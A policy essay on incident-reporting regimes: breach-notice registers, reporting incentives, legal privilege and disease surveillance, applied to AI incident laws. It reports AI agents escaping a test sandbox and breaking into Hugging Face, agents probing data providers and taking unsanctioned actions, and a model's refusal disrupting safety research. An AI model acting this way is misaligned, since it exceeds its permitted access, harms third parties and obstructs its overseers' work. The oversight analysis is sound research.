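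If the inference about severity is right, the incidents missing from a register will mainly be the worst ones, so the typical incident will look milder than it is. Collecting more reports of mild incidents won't correct that.

The 2018 study concerns disclosure to investors, and many cyberattacks don't expose the personal data that state breach laws protect. A second study (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2019) found that managers were less likely to withhold news of an attack and trade on it when state law clearly required a report than when disclosure was left more to their own judgement. This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a reporting trigger affects conduct, and it counts against triggers that depend on a developer's opinion of its own model.

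### Estimating risk from breach records

Insurers need to know how often breaches happen, and lists compiled from breach notices are among their main sources. A 2022 Society of Actuaries report on cyber-risk modelling includes the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list among the datasets that actuaries use. Yet researchers who use these lists disagree about whether breaches are becoming more common. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) analysed a decade of the Clearinghouse's records and found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches, while later studies of other databases reported growth. *SoK*, a 2021 review by Woods and Böhme of research on measuring cyber risk, describes the increase as contested.

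Avanzi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how the lists grew. The Clearinghouse drew heavily on state attorneys general, who began receiving filings in different years. California's filings began in 2012 and came to make up almost 10% of the list, so some of the apparent growth in breaches came from new reporting duties. The sizes of the breaches also varied by state. Only 7% of the breaches that Indiana published affected more than 500 of its residents, compared with 90% in Washington, which requires filings only for larger breaches.

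The sources did not even count breaches the same way. In 2017, intruders broke into a hotel booking system run by the travel technology company Sabre. The Clearinghouse recorded one breach, while the state registers recorded one for Sabre and another for each client that filed a notice.

Avanzi and colleagues tried to improve on this by using the state registers directly. Seventeen attorneys general published breach data in 2023, but only eight states gave the date each breach occurred. The researchers analysed those eight separately, excluded the years before filing became compulsory, and compared only breaches of similar size.

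They then estimated how many breaches had happened but hadn't yet been reported to the state, using a method that insurers apply to late claims. If the state normally receives reports of 65% of breaches within six months, and it has received 130 reports of breaches that happened six months ago, the true number is probably about 200.

An official relying on the latest raw counts would have thought breaches were falling after 2020, but the corrected figures were fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. The raw counts were misleading because companies had been taking longer to report. In 2017 they reported more than 30% of breaches to the state in the quarter they occurred, but by 2021 that share had fallen to less than 15%.

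This study is the strongest evidence that differing state laws can still produce a usable trend, though it took a great deal of work and covered only eight states. The researchers didn't attempt a national estimate. They couldn't tell whether companies had become slower to discover breaches or slower to report them, because only Maine recorded discovery dates. The states' trends resembled each other, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the same breaches appeared in several registers. They also had to assume that companies' willingness to report stayed constant within each state.

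The method also needs many reports. Avanzi and colleagues gave less weight to groups of breaches that averaged fewer than five notifications per cell in their quarterly tables, and AI incident reports are unlikely to reach that average.

Even a reliable count would leave out much of the information needed to estimate risk. Woods and Böhme warn that simple correlations can make higher security spending appear to cause more compromises, probably because the companies that attackers target most also spend the most. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of being targeted, an analyst needs to know what protections each company had, which breach registers don't record. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap* that estimating a company's risk requires data from across its industry on security, incidents and losses, which companies have considered too sensitive to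 share. They propose cryptographic methods that let a group of companies calculate joint statistics without revealing their individual figures. AI developers could use similar methods to pool incident rates, although there are so few developers that even a joint figure might reveal something about individual companies.

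## What audits of breach notices and state registers found

A list of breaches is enough to count them, but learning from them depends on what companies write about them. A few states publish the letters that companies send to residents, so researchers have been able to check what those letters contain.

### What the letters contain

Bisogni read the letters that California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont had posted for 2014. Many companies had filed the same letter in more than one state, so the roughly 710 filings contained 445 different letters. Most explained what had happened reasonably well, with 92% giving at least two of three facts: the type of event, its cause and the company's response. But only 166 gave both the date of the breach and the date the company discovered it, and 70 gave neither. None gave the number of people affected, although companies often included that figure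 in the letter they sent to the attorney general at about the same time.

About 30% of the letters had a reassuring tone, with phrases such as "we have no reason to believe". The share was 45% when the company had exposed the data by mistake and 18% when the cause was hacking or malware. Bisogni takes this as a sign that companies play down the breaches they are most responsible for. But a misdirected email is usually less dangerous than a hack, so some of the reassurance may have been justified.

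Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, studied letters from the first half of 2018. They downloaded 548 files from Maryland's register, removed duplicates and files with no letter to consumers, and randomly chose 161 of the remaining 326. A standard formula based on word and sentence length rated 97% of the letters difficult or fairly difficult to read. The median letter was 1,575 words long and recommended eight protective actions. A credit freeze is among the most effective of these, but 73% of the letters mentioned it only in an appendix.

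Hedging words such as "may" or "potentially" appeared in 70% of the letters and often made it unclear whether the breach had involved the recipient's own data. Some of this hedging is honest, especially in states where unauthorized access alone triggers a notice. In 40% of the letters, the company wrote that it had no evidence of misuse. That can be true, but it is of little use to the recipient, because a company rarely sees what thieves do with stolen data.

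In total, 93% of the letters gave the cause of the breach, even though Maryland's law didn't require it. Companies seem to have done this out of habit, and they could stop without breaking the law.

The sample also shows that California's template had in effect standardised the headings used in other states, though not the text beneath them. The letters came from Maryland's register, yet two-thirds had headings, and 94% of those with headings used the wording California requires.

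### The growing share of notices without a cause

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, has tracked publicly reported breaches since 2005. It counts "data compromises", which include both stolen data and data left exposed online. For each compromise, it looks for an attack vector, the method behind it, such as phishing or ransomware. Its categories also cover lost devices and human error.

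The figures up to 2024 in the table below come from the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025), and the last column follows from its breakdown by type of attack. The later figures come from the center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) and *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

| Year | Compromises | Notices without an attack vector | Share of all notices | Share of cyberattack notices |
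|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,278 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2020 | 1,107 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2021 | 1,859 | 122 | 7% | 7% |
| 2022 | 1,798 | 720 | 40% | 44% |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 1,450 | 45% | 58% |
| 2024 | 3,158 | 2,065 | 65% | 70% |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 2,324 | 70% | – |
| 2026, first half | 1,803 | – | 76% | – |

According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Q3 2022 Data Breach Analysis* (2022), only 16 cyberattack notices omitted the cause of the attack between the start of 2019 and September 2021, but 617 did in the next twelve months.

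The Center has also used a stricter measure, the share of notices with details of both the attack and the victims. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this share fell from 72% in 2019 to 34% in 2022. Many notices were therefore already incomplete in 2019, nearly always because they lacked information about the victims.

When breach notices omit the cause, it is impossible to track particular kinds of attack. Notices that named ransomware fell from 352 in 2021 to 188 in 2024, while cyberattack notices that gave no method rose from 110 to 1,756. If any number of those could have involved ransomware, the true total was between 352 and 462 in 2021 and between 188 and 1,944 in 2024. Ransomware breaches could therefore have fallen by more than half or risen more than fivefold.

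### Why companies stopped giving causes

The Center has offered two explanations. When the share first jumped, Digital Transactions reported that the leading reason appeared to be federal court decisions requiring victims to prove actual harm. Such decisions give companies a reason to leave out details that would help a plaintiff. The timing fits, since the Supreme Court tightened the requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* in June 2021, a few months before the jump.

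More recently the Center has blamed the state laws, including their harm exemptions and differing rules on content. Loose rules let companies leave out the cause of a breach, but much the same laws were in force when nearly every notice included it, so they don't explain why so many companies began omitting it in late 2021.

Companies seem to be taking longer to report breaches. This weakens a less suspicious explanation, that they are filing before they know what happened. Among 13,729 breaches from 2020 to 2025, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that the most common gap between breach and notice was 91 to 180 days, and nearly a third took longer than that. The median in California was 136 days, compared with 58 in the 2014 letters Bisogni studied. The two samples cover different states, but the difference is consistent with Avanzi and colleagues' finding that reporting delays had been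 growing.

But these delays are counted from the date of the breach, so a company that discovered an intrusion late may still have had little time to investigate it. Some investigations also never find the cause. Late discovery and failed investigations probably explain part of the missing information, but it is hard to see why investigations across the country would begin to fail within a few months. Listed companies can presumably afford better investigators than most, yet 74% of their cyberattack notices in 2024 omitted the method of attack, compared with 69% for other organisations.

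A changing mix of breaches doesn't explain the rise either. Cyberattacks, the category with the most unexplained notices, fell from 87% of compromises in 2021 to 80% in 2024. The share from financial services grew from 15% to 23%. But even if every financial services notice in 2024 had omitted the cause, 55% of notices from other industries would have omitted it too. In 2021, at most 8% of notices from those other industries did.

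Changes in which notices the list includes probably don't explain most of the rise in the share without a cause. The list grew by 78% in 2023, and if the additions came from states that publish only brief tables, that share would have risen even if companies wrote the same notices as before. But it rose by only five percentage points that year. The large increases came in 2022 and 2024, when the total hardly changed and the number of notices giving a method fell by 659 each year.

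The Center may also have become stricter about what counts as a cause. Its 2019 count of notices without a cause does look too low, at two out of 1,278, since Zou and colleagues found no cause in 7% of their 2018 letters. The Center may have accepted vaguer descriptions in those years, or filled gaps from news reports, which Bisogni lists among the Center's sources.

The letters alone also suggest that companies are explaining less, though the decline may be smaller than the fall from nearly 100% to 24% in the Center's figures. At least 32% of the 2018 letters blamed phishing or malware. Of the 2025 breaches for which the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could find a letter, 17% had one that named any specific attack method. The comparison is rough because the samples and coding rules differ. Litigation best fits the decline's sudden start, but the Center's data can't prove that it was the cause.

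### What the registers publish

Some of the detail is missing because states don't publish it. Massachusetts, Texas, Indiana and Oregon supplied more than half of the filings that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected for 2025, and it found that all four publish summary tables instead of letters. These tables usually give the company's name and the filing date, and may also give the date of the breach, the number of residents affected, or a label such as "hacking". The Oregon Department of Justice tells companies on its *Data Breaches* page to include a sample letter when they report a breach, so the state should have letters that researchers can't find in its database.

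Other states publish more. In 2018, according to Zou and colleagues, five states put the letters online: California, Iowa, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* follow a structured form and include the filer's name and law firm, the number of Maine residents affected and a space for the national total. The form also has fields for the dates of the breach, its discovery and the notice to consumers.

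If every state published its letters, researchers would not necessarily learn the causes of more breaches. The Clearinghouse had letters for 1,647 of the 4,080 breaches in its 2025 report. The phrase "suspicious activity" appeared in 80% of those letters, far more often than any method of attack.

The Clearinghouse merges filings that seem to concern the same breach and takes the largest count in any of them as the number of people affected. This works if at least one filing gives a national total. If each state publishes only its own count, the recorded number covers only the worst-hit state. The Clearinghouse would record the five-state breach in the earlier example as affecting 600 people instead of 3,000.

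The notices that the Clearinghouse found for the breach of PowerSchool, which keeps records for thousands of school districts, counted only a small fraction of the people reportedly affected. News reports suggested that the breach involved up to 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. The largest state filing, in Texas, listed about 800,000 people, and all the counts the Clearinghouse could find totaled less than 900,000. PowerSchool had filed only for districts whose data it hosted. Districts that kept data on their own systems had to file for themselves, and the Clearinghouse found notices from ten of them.

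Officials would also see a different national trend depending on whose count they used. Between 2020 and 2025, the Identity Theft Resource Center's annual count tripled from 1,107 to 3,322, while the Clearinghouse's count of newly reported breaches rose by only 17%, from 3,317 to 3,892. The two organisations use different definitions and sources, and the Center may have become better at finding breaches.

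### One breach in five registers

Conduent, a contractor that processes documents and payments for companies and government agencies, discovered on 13 January 2025 that intruders had been in its network since October 2024. In April it told investors that the breach involved a significant number of people but gave no figure. It began filing with the states in October 2025, about nine months after the discovery.

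| State | What its register or website showed | Whom the count covered |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | more than 400,000 at first, 15,494,592 by February 2026 | Texans |
| Oregon | 10,515,849 | apparently the whole country |
| Maine | 374, plus 25 in what seems to be a second filing | Maine residents |
| Iowa | a letter from Conduent's lawyers | – |
| Wisconsin | more than 25 million | the whole country |

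The Texas figure changed the most. The Record first reported more than 400,000 Texans affected, and later reports gave 4 million (SecurityWeek) and 14,791,500 (teiss' *Conduent data breach impact expands as Texas filing shows nearly 14.8 million*). The HIPAA Guide's *Conduent Business Services Confirms 2024 Data Breach Affected 62.2 Million Individuals* gives the final figure in the table. By then, the Texas count alone exceeded the national total in Oregon's register.

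Oregon has about 4.2 million residents, so its figure of 10.5 million must include people elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Conduent Breach Surges to Over 25M, Could Be Largest in US History* nevertheless combined the Oregon and Texas figures as if each state had counted only its own residents. Perhaps by coincidence, the result was close to the national total in PYMNTS's *Wisconsin Reveals Conduent Breach Affected 25 Million Americans*. Both totals are far below the later 62.2 million in the HIPAA Guide's headline. The Clearinghouse's 2025 report, using figures available at the end of that year, put the breach at 10.8 million.

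Maine's form has a space for the national total, but a spokesperson for the attorney general told Cybersecurity Dive that Conduent hadn't provided the number. The register entry lists 374 Maine residents, while Cybersecurity Dive reported 334 and The Record 378. Another entry on the Maine Attorney General's website has the same lawyer and breach dates but lists 25 residents. The entries don't share an incident number, so a reader can't be sure whether those 25 are additional people.

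The registers also described different parts of the event. Texas listed the kinds of data involved, including Social Security numbers and medical information, according to CRN's *Conduent Breach Affected At Least 10.5M Victims*. The second Maine entry gave the dates and the cause, "External system breach (hacking)". Iowa published the lawyers' letter itself, Conduent's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), which describes the company's business and calls the breach a "data incident". Reading several registers therefore gives a fuller account than reading one, but the reader has to recognize that the entries cover the same breach and that their numbers measure different things.

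### One federal form for health data

Breaches of health information have a national register. Since 2009, federal law has required hospitals, insurers and their contractors to report such breaches to the Department of Health and Human Services. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must report it within 60 days of discovery, and the department lists it on a public website. Every entry has the same fields, including the number of people affected, the report date, a broad type such as "hacking/IT incident" and where the data was stored, such as a network server.

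With a single form, readers can tell whom a number covers, which was unclear in Conduent's state filings. If a health insurer had suffered the five-state breach, the register would show all 3,000 people, including those in Arizona and Kansas. Researchers can also compare organisations across the country without adjusting for different state thresholds.

Federal reporting doesn't ensure prompt numbers or clear causes. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its first federal report, that July, listed 500 people affected, a placeholder. The company raised its estimate to 190 million in January 2025, and the final figure was 192.7 million. The federal label, "Hacking/IT incident", is no more informative than Maine's. The public learned from executives' testimony to Congress that the attackers had used a single password on an account without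 multi-factor authentication (a second check on a user's identity).

The health register also doesn't list smaller breaches individually, and it leaves out companies that hold no health data covered by the federal rules. When a contractor loses data belonging to many hospitals, the contractor can report for all of them or each hospital can report separately, so the same breach can appear more than once.

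Securities regulation also has a uniform rule. Since 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. An analysis by the law firm Paul Hastings, cited by the Identity Theft Resource Center, found that disclosures rose by 60% but fewer than 10% included details of the incident's impact. Companies can therefore all follow the same national rule and still disclose little about their incidents.

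### What only the states published

State registers have nevertheless revealed many breaches that federal agencies would not have published. The 445 letters in Bisogni's sample were equivalent to 57% of the American breaches on the Identity Theft Resource Center's list for 2014, though the four states that posted them had only 15% of the country's residents. The press would have reported some of the breaches anyway, but 291 of the letters appeared in just one of the four registers. One came from an online restaurant delivery service in San Diego, a business too small and local for either the health register or the securities rules to cover.

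Bisogni instead concludes that, because four states accounted for more than half of the known breaches, there must be many more that other states never made public, and that a federal law could collect them all. That would be an improvement only if the federal office published what it received. In 2014, 18 states required companies to notify the attorney general, but only four of them put the letters online.

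Multiple registers also make it harder for a company to keep the public from learning how many people a breach affected. Conduent gave investors no figure and left the total blank in its Maine filing, but it reported one in Oregon. In February 2026 the Texas attorney general demanded documents from Conduent and one of its clients, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas. States can also act together. A group of them obtained $49.5 million from the software company Blackbaud, which had played down a breach and led its customers to believe they didn't need to notify anyone.

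Audits of breach notices depend on a few state offices continuing to publish them. Maryland supplied 250 of the letters in Bisogni's sample, more than any other state, and all 161 in the study by Zou and colleagues. Maryland published no breach notifications in 2025, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse.

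## What models and interviews say about why companies report little

Audits show what companies leave out of their notices, but not why. Economic models of the choice a company faces after an incident help explain the omissions, as do interviews with the lawyers and investigators the company calls in.

### The cost of silence

A company that reports an incident pays for it in legal fees, bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from regulators. A company that stays silent pays only if someone finds out. In the simplest model, it reports when

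chance of detection × penalty > cost of reporting

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a company puts the chance of detection at 10%, its expected penalty for not reporting is at most $100,000, so it reports only if reporting costs less than that. If reporting costs more than $1 million, the company doesn't report even when detection is certain.

That last result can't be right, because detection usually brings the publicity and the lawsuits as well as the penalty. A better rule is

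chance of detection × (penalty + cost of reporting) > cost of reporting

The table gives the highest reporting cost at which a company would still report under each rule, assuming a $1 million penalty.

| Chance of detection | Simplest rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $53,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $111,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $333,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $9 million |
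| 99% | $990,000 | $99 million |

The penalty gives companies little reason to report incidents that only a few employees know about. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would barely cover legal fees. When outsiders are almost certain to find out, the same penalty makes reporting cheaper than staying silent, even if reporting costs tens of millions of dollars. On this reasoning, Cal OES should mostly receive reports of incidents that would have become known anyway.

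A public report can cost a company much more than a confidential one. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, cite an estimate that companies lose an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. A company worth $10 billion would lose $210 million, so it would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above 99.5%. If a confidential report cost $200,000 in legal work, the company would benefit from filing at any chance of detection above 17%.

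An unclear law lowers the expected penalty further. If the chance of detection is 50%, but the company's lawyers see only a 30% chance that a court would consider the event reportable, the expected penalty falls from $500,000 to $150,000.

AI developers can easily face this kind of doubt. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the definition that the three state laws share and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that hadn't occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A company may have to investigate before it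 knows whether the risk has risen, and by then it has a strong interest in the answer.

### Audits and honest ignorance

Laube and Böhme's model adds a regulator who can check on companies. Two identical companies have connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company first decides how much to spend on security. A company that suffers a breach may not notice it; in the paper's illustrations, it notices 80% of the time. If it notices, it decides whether to tell the regulator, who uses the report to help the other company protect itself.

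The reporting company gains nothing from its own report. The regulator therefore audits some of the silent companies and fines any that turn out to have had a breach. If *D* is the cost of disclosure and *S* is the fine, a company that knows about a breach reports it when the chance of an audit is at least

*D* / (*D* + *S*)

This is the better rule from above, with audits as the only means of detection, so even an enormous fine has no effect without them. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so a law that covered them all would require over 40,000 audits.

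A larger fine would reduce that number. If the fine were nine times the cost of disclosure, the regulator would need to audit only 10% of companies, or 8,000. But the auditors in the model can't tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so they fine both. With the larger fine, fewer companies get caught for breaches they never noticed, but each one caught loses five times as much. The threat of audits can also push companies to spend more on security than it is worth.

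For these reasons, Laube and Böhme find that a duty to report reduces total costs only under fairly demanding conditions. Breaches must spread easily between companies, reporting must be cheap, and companies must notice most of their own breaches. The regulator must also be good at turning reports into useful advice, and Laube and Böhme note that no empirical evidence supports optimism about that.

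Audits are far more practical because there are so few AI developers. Auditing half of eight companies takes four audits. But audits in the model find every breach, and AI developers have trouble finding incidents in their own records. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search for cases where its models had reached real outside systems missed one of four, and that OpenAI expected a review of its agents' logs to take months. If audits find only half of the unreported incidents, the regulator has to audit twice as often, which in the example with equal costs means auditing every company every time.

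Developers may also fail to meet the condition that companies notice their own breaches. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. If developers miss breaches, a fine for failing to report would often punish poor monitoring instead of concealment. Poor monitoring may deserve a penalty, but a legislature could also require better monitoring directly.

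### Why silence doesn't give a company away

According to one well-known argument in economics, companies will disclose everything even if they aren't required to. Suppose five companies had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year, and each knows its own number and can prove it. If they all stay silent, customers assume each had the average, which is 2. The companies with 0 and 1 look better if they publish their numbers, so they do. Customers then assume that the remaining companies average 3, so the company with 2 publishes as well. That raises the average among the silent companies to 3.5, so the company with 3 publishes, and customers can infer that the last company had 4.

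Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain why this process can stop early. It depends on customers knowing that every company has information to disclose. Suppose there are five more companies that never checked for incidents, and their incidents also average 2. If the companies with 3 and 4 incidents stay silent, the seven silent companies average about 2.4. The company with 3 now looks better if it stays silent than if it discloses, because customers can't tell it or the company with 4 from the companies that never checked.

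AI developers can't claim ignorance as easily as most companies, because they are known to test and monitor their models. But critical safety incidents should be rare, so if Cal OES hears nothing from a developer for a year, the most likely explanation is that nothing reportable happened. A developer that did have an incident therefore runs little risk by not reporting it, at least until someone else discovers it.

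### The incentive not to investigate

A duty to report could reduce this problem by forcing companies with bad news to come forward, but Polinsky and Shavell's main point is that it also makes companies less keen to look for bad news. A company can publish a good test result and bury a bad one if disclosure is voluntary, but it loses customers over a bad result if it has to disclose it.

The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose a developer sees something odd in its logs. A full investigation would cost $300,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a reportable incident. Finding one would let the company fix the fault and save $2.5 million, but reporting it would cost $2 million. Without a duty to report, the average benefit of investigating is $500,000, so the company investigates. With the duty, the average benefit is only $100,000, less than the investigation would cost, so the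 company doesn't investigate and the state learns nothing, even though the company hasn't concealed anything.

Polinsky and Shavell show that the public can be better off with or without a duty to disclose. A duty reveals more of what companies know, but companies may investigate less and so know less. If the government could also control how much companies investigate, the duty would clearly be better. In practice, the government controls this only in part. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

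Less investigation isn't always a loss. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) found that sellers who can withhold bad news gather too much information, and it favoured requiring them to disclose. Some of that information is only foreknowledge, which doesn't make anything more valuable. The cause of an AI incident, however, could help other developers avoid the same failure, so society loses more when a company decides not to look for it.

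By contrast, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models companies that divide their spending between preventing breaches and detecting them. It finds that a duty to report can lead companies to spend too much on detection and too little on prevention.

The disagreement probably comes from how each treats ignorance. In Laube and Böhme's work on audits, the regulator fines a company for a breach it never noticed, so the company has good reason to look. In the logs example, nobody penalises the developer for failing to investigate. If the duty to report an AI incident begins only when the developer discovers it, the logs example fits better, and a company can lawfully avoid reporting incidents by not looking hard for them. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard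 for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

Liability can make underreporting better or worse. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if a company has to pay for all the harm its product causes, customers don't need to know the risk, so the company loses nothing by revealing it. If the company pays only when it was careless, it still has an incentive to hide bad news. Plaintiffs then also have to prove carelessness, and their best evidence may be in the company's internal investigation.

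### Investigations that leave no report

American courts generally won't make a company hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, or documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. After a cyberattack, companies therefore often have a law firm hire the technical investigators and direct their work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines the effects of this arrangement through 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022.

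None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed recent rulings in lawsuits against the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's, which had made them doubt that courts would keep such reports confidential. One lawyer commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in less than 25% after it.

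When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually edit it. One lawyer's guidelines banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements and the client makes only three, a later breach through one of the other six will look like negligence.

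The written record is also biased. Several lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when the company's security had been good, and less willing when it had been very poor. An insurer or regulator who collected every written report would therefore get too favourable a picture of companies' security, just as they would from the attacks that listed companies disclose.

Insurers almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators because lawyers fear that sharing a document with an outsider will forfeit its legal protection. One insurance broker described lawyers who showed slides to insurers but wouldn't let them take screenshots. One law firm told regulators that it would answer any question orally but never release documents. One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because companies usually hadn't written any.

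One exception is a state insurance regulator that could usually obtain information about breaches at insurance companies because it could threaten to revoke their licences. Another is the payment card industry, which requires an approved investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results. Companies accept this because it is in their contracts. Cal OES doesn't license AI developers, so it can't threaten to revoke their licences.

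The Rutter's ruling came in July 2021, a few months before the sharp rise in breach notices that gave no cause. The two may be connected, since a lawyer who keeps the cause out of a report for fear of lawsuits has the same reason to leave it out of a notice.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a practice works and what reasons people give for it, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Their sample was fairly broad and included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. But the researchers found some interviewees through recommendations from others, and some interviewees had a stake in the answer. Investigators sell reports, so they have a commercial reason to complain when lawyers don't want them. The lawyers' own accounts are more persuasive because they were admitting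 to a practice that makes them look bad. The study also didn't compare later breaches at companies with and without written reports, so its evidence that security suffers is the interviewees' opinion.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, argues that liability leads companies to hide forensic findings, and that there is no reason to expect AI companies to differ. Developers already face lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots' alleged role in suicides, so their lawyers have good reason to be careful. But a developer's own engineers have to diagnose a fault to fix it, and they presumably write to each other as they work. Courts rarely protect documents from disclosure if a company would have produced them in the normal course of business. AI incidents should therefore leave better records than many cyberattacks do, unless lawyers take charge early.

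The state may receive little of that record. Arnold and Llerena describe the AI laws as requiring little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. A developer can provide both without explaining what went wrong.

### Reasons to report anyway

Employees can make it much riskier for a company to stay silent. If 50 people know about an incident and each has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them will is 39%. When the penalty is $1 million and reporting costs $500,000, the better rule requires a 33% chance of detection to make a company report, so this company would report. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 10% and the company stays silent. Most of the lawyers in the privilege study limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision makers, and technical staff often had to leave calls once they had answered questions.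 The lawyers did this to protect confidentiality in court, but it also leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

Outsiders have found AI incidents too. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe how Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used public traces to show that AI agents had been probing data providers for weaknesses since at least March 2026. That was two months before the earliest incident developers had disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

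These discoveries help most when an agent has touched somebody else's systems. OpenAI has been notifying dozens of third parties about its agents' activity, and it couldn't reasonably expect all of them to keep quiet. Outsiders have nothing to find when an incident stays inside a developer's own network. Deception of the developer, the one kind of reportable incident that doesn't require injury or damage, may well stay inside that network.

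Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for developers with trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears for intellectual property contributed to under-reporting. But a state's promise not to publish a report won't necessarily keep it from plaintiffs. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for all documents produced in response to an incident, whether or not a lawyer was involved. A company would keep that protection even if it shared the documents with insurers or regulators. To stop careless companies from hiding behind the protection, they would also require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. An AI company might then have to give the state an agent's logs and permissions, while its engineers' discussion of who was at fault would stay protected.

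Some developers also seem to value a reputation for candour. Anthropic published accounts of the four incidents in which its models reached real systems, and outsiders might have discovered those eventually. It also described an internal case that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering, in which a refusal by its models disrupted safety research and went unnoticed for three days. A developer that presents itself as careful may gain more from such accounts than it loses, particularly if the incident did little harm.

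Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is mostly voluntary, so companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage, but only if regulators examined the companies that stayed silent as closely as those that reported.

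## What other divided reporting systems show about combining data

Even if every developer reported every incident in full, someone would still have to combine the reports that different states received. No public office does this for data breaches. Other fields also divide reporting among many offices. Their systems range from those that produce reliable national trends to those that miss almost everything.

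### How state disease reports become national counts

State laws, not federal ones, require doctors and laboratories to report infectious diseases. The reports go to state or local health departments, which choose whether to pass them to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System Supporting Statement Section A* (2025) lists 60 jurisdictions that send it reports, including all 50 states. The official US figures for about 120 conditions come from these reports.

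This arrangement took decades to build. The Surgeon General first met state health officers in 1903 to discuss it. By 1912 the states had a list of five diseases to report immediately by telegraph and ten to report monthly by letter. State epidemiologists took over the list in the 1950s, and CDC funds their organisation, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE).

CSTE writes the definitions that make the states' figures comparable. A member proposes criteria for what counts as a case of a disease. According to CSTE's *Position Statements*, experts and committees review the proposal, members comment on it, and representatives of the state and territorial health agencies vote at an annual meeting. CSTE's board can approve an urgent definition between meetings. Members can also vote to make the condition nationally notifiable, which means they recommend that every state require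 reports of it, but each state still has to change its own rules.

These definitions exist only for counting cases, and CDC says doctors shouldn't use them to diagnose or treat anyone. States could similarly keep their own legal triggers for reporting AI incidents while sorting the reports they receive by a common definition.

Each case notification has twelve compulsory fields, and CDC's system rejects any message that is missing one and returns an error. All other fields are optional. A dashboard shows each health department which messages CDC received and which failed, so staff can correct the failed ones. CDC estimates that an average state spends 75 hours a year reconciling its figures. All 60 jurisdictions receive federal money, part of which they can spend on their reporting systems.

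A shared definition doesn't guarantee national coverage. When CDC filed its 2025 document, 34 states required reports of yersiniosis, a bacterial infection. Eight required reports of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, and four required reports of firearm injuries. Readers of a national table need to know whether a blank means that a state had no cases or that it didn't require reports.

### When the states departed from the definition

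States may stop using a shared definition if it is too hard to apply, as some did with Lyme disease. Until 2022, a health department had to collect clinical information about a patient before it could count the case. That was too much work in some of the states with the most cases, so Massachusetts, New York and others adopted their own methods. CDC often couldn't accept the resulting reports.

From 2017 to 2019, Massachusetts recorded an average of 2.1 Lyme disease cases per 100,000 people a year, while neighbouring New Hampshire recorded 109.4. Ticks don't differ enough across the state line to explain that gap. In 2022 the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists and the CDC let states with many cases count them from laboratory results alone, and the rate became 71.9 in Massachusetts and 78.8 in New Hampshire.

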